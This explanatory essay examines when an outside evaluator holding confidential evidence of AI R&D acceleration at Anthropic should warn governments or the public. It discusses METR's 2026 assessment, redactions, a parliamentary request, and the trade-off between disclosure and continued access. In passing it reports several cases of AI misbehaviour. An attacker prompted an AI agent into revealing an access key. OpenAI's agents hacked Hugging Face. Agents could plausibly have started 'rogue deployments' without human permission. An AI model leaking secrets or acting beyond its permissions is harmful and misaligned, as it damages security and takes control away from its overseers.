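# When a holder of confidential evidence of AI acceleration should warn governments or the public

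## What the holder knows and what was promised

A confidential holder is a person or body outside an AI developer, such as an evaluator, an auditor or a government institute, that has non-public evidence from the developer under a promise of confidentiality. Some holders now have evidence about AI R&D acceleration, which is the factor by which AI systems speed up AI research and development compared with an earlier period or with no AI help. A high factor would leave governments and the public less time to prepare for powerful AI than they think they have, and the holder may learn this before they do. The problem was largely theoretical until November 2026, when the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR study its internal data but kept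 the right to remove non-public information from what METR published.

### How a speed-up could feed on itself

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can help with each, and the help can compound. If an AI system improves the software behind AI, for example by finding a better training method, the result can be a more capable system that finds the next improvement. Many copies could work in parallel, day and night, if the company has the compute (the processing power of its chips) to run them.

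If the loop ran fast enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that capabilities rise far faster than before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as years' worth of advances in months or less. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better chips must first be made in factories.

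Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how fast the easy ideas run out. The paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a ratio from economics, r = λ/β, where λ measures how strongly extra research effort raises the rate of progress and β measures how strongly past progress lowers it. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software also doubles the effective research effort, and that the first doubling takes twelve months. If r is exactly 1, every later doubling also takes twelve months. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the time halves at every step, the next doublings take six months, three months and six weeks, and the whole series fits inside two years, until it runs into some physical limit. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop dies out.

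Good estimates of r for frontier AI are hard to find. The estimates in that paper come from software research in general. They may be high enough for runaway growth, but they are not conclusive. Chan and colleagues add that a shortage of compute, or difficulty fitting AI into real work, could weaken the effect.

A holder who reports a speedup also has to say whether the number describes researchers' work or AI progress, because the two can differ widely. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers would have to work to double the growth rate of AI capabilities. Part of that growth comes from training compute rather than software, so software progress would have to run about two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on compute for experiments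 as well as labour, so in Cotra's simple model researchers would have to work at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast. After some months of using up easy ideas more quickly, the requirement rises to perhaps ten times, a figure Cotra calls very uncertain. A company's researchers could therefore be working ten times as fast in the same month that its progress has doubled.

### The data outsiders lack

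An investigator needs records from inside a developer to measure any of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning (two main phases of training), the compute spent on each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of AI speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures and grade each by how sensitive a company would find it. The main kinds of data differ a good deal in what they can establish and in what a company risks by releasing them.

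| Data | What they could establish | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | Whether capabilities inside the company are running ahead of those the public can test | Rivals learn what is coming |
| Training compute, and how the company divides its chips among uses | Whether progress comes from better methods or just from more hardware; a shift of chips towards the company's own AI agents suggests automation | Rivals learn its resources and research productivity (Chan and colleagues: high sensitivity) |
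| Experiment throughput, meaning how many experiments a team completes in a given time | Whether AI help reaches finished research or stops at faster coding | Rivals learn how the research runs |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | How much of the steering people still do | Rivals learn its strategy (Chan and colleagues: high sensitivity) |
| Staff surveys and interviews | Where employees notice a speed-up and what still holds them back | Little, for survey answers (Chan and colleagues: low sensitivity) |

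Survey answers, the easiest of these to release, are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (a developer's own written assessment of the dangers its models pose) and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions were all problems, and METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Benchmark scores are better evidence if they cover unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace, but the internal scores rule that out.

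Many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024, according to Chan and colleagues, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. Belfield (2025) explains in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that training dates, compute and expected capability would give competitors insight into release dates, performance or costs. Anthropic adds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that malicious actors could use some of the information.

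Anthropic gave a further reason for withholding evidence in its November assessment, where it described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, publishing evidence of acceleration might cause more of it. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same passages.

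The public mostly knows what developers choose to tell it, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* when reporting on METR's findings for the Associated Press. Even insiders may find out late. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag behind events, so there may be much less time left to act by the time a trend looks alarming.

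### Who gets in, and on what terms

METR is the clearest example of a holder of confidential evidence. It lists pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers do give it free access to their models.

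Access comes with conditions on what the holder can disclose. A non-disclosure agreement forbids the holder from sharing what it learns. A redaction right lets the developer remove non-public information from what the holder publishes. Under publication review, the developer sees the text before release, and in the strictest version the holder can't publish without the developer's approval.

METR has worked under several combinations of these. Some of its older arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the public report and received only a courtesy draft a week ahead. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and could leave the pilot silently at any point before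 it had approved such information for the report. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

For the November assessment, Anthropic could again redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The same terms covered METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report.

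The promise of confidentiality also binds individual staff. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, animal codenames for unreleased models, and a rule against commenting on developers based on non-public information. Staff are told to be careful even about confirming that they lack access to something, since a denial narrows down what they do have, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they leave an employee who sees something frightening with few permitted ways to say so informally, so in practice a warning has to come from the organisation.

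METR's dependence on Anthropic's cooperation may make it less willing to give a warning. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the arrangement cannot work because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR concedes some of this in its report on the spring pilot. It says that the work relies on strong relationships with companies, that this set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to prefer the milder reading of an ambiguous fact. However, the terms did not stop METR from publishing in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before.

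### Conclusions, notices and evidence

A holder can do three things that arguments about disclosure often conflate: state a conclusion, give notice that it is withholding evidence, and disclose the evidence itself so that the recipient can judge without relying on the holder. In November, METR stated its highest-level conclusions freely and gave notice of the gaps with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It disclosed only part of the evidence because Anthropic had redacted a majority of what METR found most informative.

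Someone who sees the data has to trust the holder's honesty, but someone who hears only a conclusion has to trust its judgement too. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had multiple plausible interpretations.

A redaction notice can hint at what was withheld. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the very information it had agreed to leave out. Mowshowitz read the notice as a hint that a stronger case lay behind the published one, so at least one reader treated it as an argument, though no outsider could examine it. A report with no marked redactions may still leave out evidence. In an updated review of the February risk report, METR recorded no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, but noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evaluations, monitoring and survey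 results.

A warning is a statement whose author wants the audience to act against a danger. It doesn't have to include the evidence, so a private call to a minister can be a warning even if the caller gives no figures. Disclosing evidence may not be a warning, as when a growth estimate and its data appear in a technical appendix.

### The dilemma

The holder has the evidence only because it promised the developer confidentiality. Other people may need that evidence to protect themselves, and they may go unprepared if the holder stays silent. But breaking the promise will probably end the holder's access, and other developers may respond by refusing access to outside evaluators. The next danger may then grow with no outsider watching.

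Good contracts reduce the dilemma. If a contract lets the holder publish its conclusions freely, as METR's did in November, the holder can announce that acceleration is high without breaking a promise. The dilemma remains when the audience doesn't believe the conclusion without the facts the developer has redacted, when the developer can veto the conclusion as well, or when the holder thinks the danger is too close to wait for the next scheduled report.

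There are three main positions on what the holder should do. The first is to publish its conclusions and keep the evidence private, which preserves access. The second is to tell governments in confidence, much as Belfield proposes that companies give their home governments details too risky or too commercially sensitive to publish. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) defends the third, that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can so that outside scientists can form their own views.

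People who take these positions disagree about whether a grave enough danger cancels a promise of secrecy, and whether officials handle a danger better when the public does not know about it. They also disagree about whether a warning would set off a panic, or a race among developers who learn that a rival is pulling ahead. They differ on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm of failing to warn of a real danger, so they ask for different degrees of certainty before the holder speaks. Some would fix the conditions for speaking in advance, while others would leave them to the holder's judgement. Two further questions are what the holder may do when the developer objects and how much of this the law has already decided.

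## The first real case: METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and noted that most of the best evidence was missing. That same week, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In early December, it refused to give the missing evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament.

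### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also lists employee surveys among the sources. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. METR used most of them for data analysis.

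Brinsa (2026) says in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful pieces of data is the date when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Public release dates are a poor guide to the timing of progress, because a model can help with research inside the company before its release, and some models are never released. The internal dates put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

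METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but its access was limited. It neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it worked from records and interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

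METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is some evidence against a bias in the other direction, towards alarm.

### How much faster

METR gave several estimates, and they don't all measure the same thing. Each multiple in the table compares the recent pace with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

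| What METR estimated | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, in METR's judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same growth under other reasonable choices of analysis | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
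| Growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Two competing explanations of the gap |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A guess, which METR calls substantially uncertain |

The index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. If the score had been rising by ten points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would mean it now rises by nineteen, so the last year brought almost two years of progress at the old pace.

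The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. Placing the hardest tasks higher on the scale makes the newest models seem to have gained more by solving them. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

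Mowshowitz reports that an earlier Anthropic document put the estimate at about 1.7, and that newer, unreleased models raised it to about 1.9.

Including models from other developers lowered it to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is probably an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would be a reason to distrust the comparison. The published data are not enough to tell which is right.

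METR's headline figure of about two is therefore a judgement based only partly on the index. Most but not all of the team reached it. METR also relied on material it could not publish.

Attributing the acceleration to AI was harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had come to account for most of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

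If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate and AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra speed, then by a rough calculation the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI would therefore be multiplying its progress by about 1.7. A company can thus double its pace without AI alone having doubled it, which affects how to read Anthropic's statements about a "factor of 2".

Staff gave a much larger number for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The number also need not conflict with the headline figure because, as Brinsa points out, a faster researcher may still have to wait for a training run, and a batch of quick experiments can turn up nothing useful.

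All of this concerns tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade. METR considered the link to broader abilities uncertain, and warned that models already score near the top on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to see. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also listed ways it could be wrong. Automation may be closer than it seemed, in which case the true acceleration could be higher. Or Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

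### What Anthropic removed

According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that METR's table lists as withheld includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The public text has no estimate of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in the methods of building AI, not in the amount of hardware. Such an estimate would measure the feedback loop more directly than a benchmark index does. The text also has no acceleration figures for the separate stages of training, so a reader can't tell whether one stage accounts for the whole increase or all of them are speeding up.

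The missing analysis of bottlenecks may matter most. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Whether that extrapolation deserves any weight depends largely on what might limit the acceleration, and outsiders know little about that beyond METR's conclusion.

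Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, gave the same reason in a post on X and added that the details had commercial value. In the post, which Brinsa quotes, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

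METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it. It used its right to comment on the redactions to say that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so the mildness of its criticism does not show that the redactions were harmless.

### Two versions of the August risk report

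Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, two days after METR's team started work. In the report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most of the coverage led with a higher rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gave more attention to acceleration.

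Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read during the assessment. Brinsa compares it with the public version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it then wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

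The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But it left out how close that guess was to a doubling and how easily the true value could be on the other side. The difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. An outsider who read only the public version could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was some distance from a doubling.

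*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, observes that Anthropic had already become noticeably less confident about the risk from automated research, though it kept the rating at "low". Its best task-based tests had saturated. Once a model passes nearly all of them, they cannot show that it lacks a dangerous ability, so the company has to rely on looser evidence about how fast its work is going.

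METR published a review of this part of the risk report on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

METR had reached a similarly split verdict on the February risk report. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before it could fully automate the work, and had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key domain. Outsiders could gather that kind of evidence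 about a released model, but not about the pace of work inside the company, which was the question by August.

The timing is also awkward for METR, which knew for part of the autumn that Anthropic was privately less certain about acceleration than its public statement suggested. METR learned this at some point between mid-August and the end of October, and the public found out on 5 November. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording but did not, so the contract did not prevent disclosure in the end.

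### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

The factor of two matters because Anthropic built it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research and development.
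2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research and development, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The wording takes the *fastest* sustained rate of the earlier era as its baseline, whereas METR used March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was slow for Anthropic, as METR thought possible, a doubling on METR's measure could fall short of a doubling on Anthropic's. But Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one. Nor does it have to show that AI caused the increase, only that this is plausible, and METR's guess of 80 per cent easily meets that standard.

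In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had read METR's public report but not the unredacted one, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. This was a personal opinion, stronger than METR's official view that Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July.

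The filing's wording does not settle the disagreement about July. Anthropic could accept in November that it was close to the threshold without conceding that its August report had missed a crossing. But the wording fits the threshold oddly, because an expected doubling is enough to meet it. A company that was sure it would soon observe a doubling would already have met the threshold.

### Parliament asks for the evidence

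Mowshowitz thought the US Congress should want to see the full report, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. But the first request came from the UK. Liam Byrne, an MP who chairs the Commons committee responsible for business, science and trade, sent a letter on 27 November to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply the complete text or justify each redaction.

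On the day of the deadline, White (2026) replied in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic would not give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and regarded the findings as serious, but that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this as a general reason and did not go through the redactions one by one. White conceded that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

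White also pointed to the public positions of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and had just published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). The refusal is in tension with these positions, because legislators setting such a limit would need to know how to measure the speed, and Anthropic was withholding most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about it.

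Byrne answered the same day with a narrower request, asking in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) for the unredacted report on a confidential basis by 11 December. White's argument had concerned what might happen if rivals got the information. Byrne accepted that there was a case against publication, but said this did not rule out showing the material in confidence to a committee with a duty of scrutiny. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. No reply from Anthropic had become public by 5 December.

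The second request is harder to refuse on the grounds White gave. Anthropic could still argue that a committee might leak the data, or that its members would need expert help to interpret it and each extra reader adds risk, but White's letter made neither argument.

Both requests went to Anthropic, so METR did not have to choose between keeping its promise to the company and sharing what it had seen with an elected body that asked. That choice would be the hardest version of the holder's dilemma, and it has not yet arisen in this case.

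### A warning that few could check

METR warned people without breaking its promise. It published a conclusion that its host might have preferred to soften, corrected the impression left by the August report, and warned of a substantial risk of further acceleration. In its opening summary, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out METR's restriction of the finding to well-specified tasks.

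Anthropic has seen everything METR saw, so its agreement with the conclusions offers some reassurance, though less than a disinterested party's would. A company about to sell shares has a commercial reason to make its progress look fast, while one that fears regulation has a reason to make it look slow, and an outsider cannot tell which motive is stronger.

A sceptic who thinks that Anthropic's progress has sped up by only 1.4 times, or even 1.1, can cite figures from the public benchmark analysis in METR's report. METR had further reasons for estimating a speed-up of about two times and for expecting no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but most of the evidence that could change the sceptic's mind is in the part of the report that Anthropic removed.

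## The case for publishing conclusions and keeping the evidence private

METR could have answered its sceptics in November by publishing what Anthropic had redacted. The case against doing so starts with METR's access, which depended on Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, by Anthropic's October description, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the pledge does not commit Anthropic to any particular evaluator. Anthropic was already in early talks with other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face, so it could drop METR and still keep the pledge.

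If a breach by METR led other developers to shut out evaluators in general, outsiders who had no say in METR's decision would also lose their access.

Cotra, who argues for open evidence, says that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately is socially and legally hard. Cotra counts this as a benefit when the details concern safety practices. But publishing evidence of acceleration would also help rivals, who would learn which stage of training is speeding up at Anthropic and could move their own chips and staff to match.

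Defenders of confidentiality can add that the public already gets most of what it needs. A minister deciding whether to prepare for faster progress needs to know how large the speed-up is, how sure the holder of the evidence is, and how much of the finding depends on what is kept private. METR covered all three in November. Few readers could interpret the underlying training data without asking an expert, probably METR itself.

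Anthropic fully endorses this arrangement, in which evaluators get deep access and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" in place of the data the company will not release. METR seems to accept it more as a compromise. It describes its mission as to "discover and publish evidence", and it has to accept redactions to discover the evidence at all.

### How METR keeps its promises

At the strictest of METR's six levels of confidentiality, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can generate or see its output, and they work on secret copies of the evaluation code. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interrogations. Colleagues log and review slips and near misses. Staff may say that one developer's model scored higher than another's on METR's tests, but METR asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no lab is close to some capability, "except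 in official communication".

Confidentiality rules also restrict what colleagues can show each other. A METR researcher who might have spotted a mistake in a colleague's interpretation of the data may not have permission to see it, so fewer people may have checked a published conclusion than the organisation's size suggests.

METR's terms for redactions have changed over time. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. METR's Lucas Sato later wrote that the published version left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, but that these omissions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought company review was reasonable for a document that METR had not intended as formal oversight, a defence that would not apply to a warning meant for governments.

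When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, it either endorsed or criticised the company's redactions. METR (2025) found one set "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) judged redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. Readers could not see the redacted text, but they had an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to remove it.

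The terms of the November assessment followed an approach METR adopted in October 2026, under which it can accept a redaction without endorsing it if it can flag the gap. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stressed that the company could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both accounts are consistent with the November report.

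METR wrote that the table and notes in that report covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore have a complete list of the important redactions, but they can't tell from it whether the redacted evidence would make them more worried than METR or less.

Readers have lost much less to confidentiality on other subjects. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face over several days. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text noted. Cotra, one of the three, thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could.

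The difference probably arises because a company can let outsiders describe how its agents misbehaved without teaching rivals to build better models. Evidence of AI R&D acceleration, however, is largely about how the company builds better models, so the company most wants to hide the most informative parts. An arrangement that worked well for the hacking incident may therefore work badly for evidence of acceleration.

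### The option to leave silently

The silent exit option in METR's spring pilot shows how much a holder may concede to get access. METR says it offered the option partly because it needed good working relationships with companies. In return, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they monitored AI and how fast they were progressing.

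METR wrote a private report for each company before the companies approved what it could disclose. A company could therefore have read METR's findings about itself and withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth left.

This is a serious weakness if the aim is to warn people about acceleration, because the company with the most alarming data has the most reason to leave. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and described it as a step towards a better model. By October, Anthropic had announced METR's presence, which would have made a quiet departure much harder.

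### Whether the holder can keep the data safe

A holder who keeps evidence private also has to protect it from theft. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the first half of the year, which it regarded as near misses.

In March, a METR researcher ran an app on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the server, prompted an AI agent on it to reveal METR's access key for public models, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic looked normal.

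In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers never discovered the flaw and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

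METR's most sensitive category of data, which includes training processes and release dates, was not exposed. If a future attack reached it, criminals or rival developers could have the data while the public still had only METR's conclusion. Secrecy therefore reduces the risk of helping rivals but does not remove it. The arrangement at Anthropic may help. EconoTimes reports that the company gave METR's team its own equipment and workspace, and evidence that stays on Anthropic's machines cannot be stolen from METR's servers.

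The incidents are also weak evidence against the claim that one lapse could end access everywhere. METR told the affected developer about the March theft and published its account of both incidents at the end of August, yet its team stayed at Anthropic until late October. The evidence is weak because nobody had stolen a company's secrets, and companies may forgive carelessness more easily than a deliberate breach.

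### What one disclosure would cost

In the access argument, the holder and the companies are players in a repeated game, meaning they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish each other for past actions. The holder therefore has to compare the value of one disclosure with the value of all the access it would lose.

Suppose a holder assesses four companies every six months and publishes only its conclusions. If the report on each company has a public value of 1 unit, each round is worth 4. Publishing the evidence from the current round would add 5 units, but all four companies would then permanently end the holder's access.

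Let *d* be the chance that the next round comes early enough to be useful, and assume the same chance again for each round after it. The expected number of useful later rounds is then *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). The table multiplies this by 4 to get the value of later access. Its last column shows what remains if the holder softens its later reports enough to halve their value.

| Chance that each next round comes in time (*d*) | Expected useful rounds | Value of later access | Value if reports are softened |
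|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 18 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 2 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the access argument is strong in ordinary times. At 90 per cent, the holder would give up 36 units to gain 5 if all four companies shut it out. Even if it doubts that they would retaliate, it should keep its promise as long as it puts the chance of losing all four above about 14 per cent. If only one company shut it out, the loss would be 9 units, still more than the gain.

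Someone who wants the holder to publish the evidence anyway has to dispute one of the inputs. They could argue that companies would not end access or become less candid after a justified breach. Or they could argue that the evidence is worth far more than 5 units, because governments won't act on a conclusion they can't check. At 90 per cent, the evidence would have to be worth more than nine full rounds of reports.

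### If the danger is near

If little time is left, the holder can do more good by publishing. When *d* is 50 per cent, for example, later access is worth only 4 units. With these values, publishing is the better choice when *d* is below about 56 per cent.

That is a very pessimistic belief, because it means the holder sees almost an even chance that its next half-yearly report will come too late to matter. The conclusions METR published in November do not support that much pessimism. They described a doubling of pace, with wide uncertainty, and no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. On these numbers METR was right to keep its promise, although a reader who takes the faster extrapolations seriously could reasonably disagree.

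A holder would have to decide whether to publish while the evidence is still uncertain. METR itself warns that events could move too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious. Disclosure does the most good while there is still time to act, but continued access also still has some value then.

If companies know that a holder will break its promise of confidentiality once the data look bad enough, they have a reason to stop sharing data just before that point. The holder would then lose access to the data when it most needed them. This is a good argument for unconditional confidentiality, or at least for writing any exceptions into the contract, so that companies agree to them before sharing anything.

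### If the holder softens its findings

The access argument assumes that later reports will be candid, but the same reasoning gives the holder a motive to tone them down. Suppose that one unflattering sentence would add half a unit to a report's value and carry a 2 per cent chance of ending all access. If later access is worth 36 units, the expected loss is 0.72 units, more than the half unit gained, so the holder cuts the sentence even if it is true and the contract allows it. Enough of these cuts would remove much of the value of the access they were meant to protect. In the middle row of the table, softening alone reverses the decision, because it reduces the value of later access from 9.3 units to 4.7, less than the 5 units from publishing now.

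METR's account of its spring pilot shows that this pressure is real. METR set a high bar for contesting redactions, held back some unflattering claims, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Companies removed some details without a note to readers, including some that supported METR's main claims. A warning about acceleration would be less useful without comparisons between companies, because a government would want to know whether one company was pulling ahead or all of them were speeding up.

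A reader who commented on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR has some protection because it refuses even donations from employees of frontier developers. But it depends on the companies for access and tokens, and the size of the March theft suggests that they supply a lot of tokens. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence from the company, and METR meets the financial criterion much better than the operational one.

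METR stands by the pilot's conclusions, which were unflattering. It found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not ones that would be hard to shut down. Its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is further evidence that it will publish unwelcome findings. The pressure seems to have affected details and emphasis more than the main conclusions.

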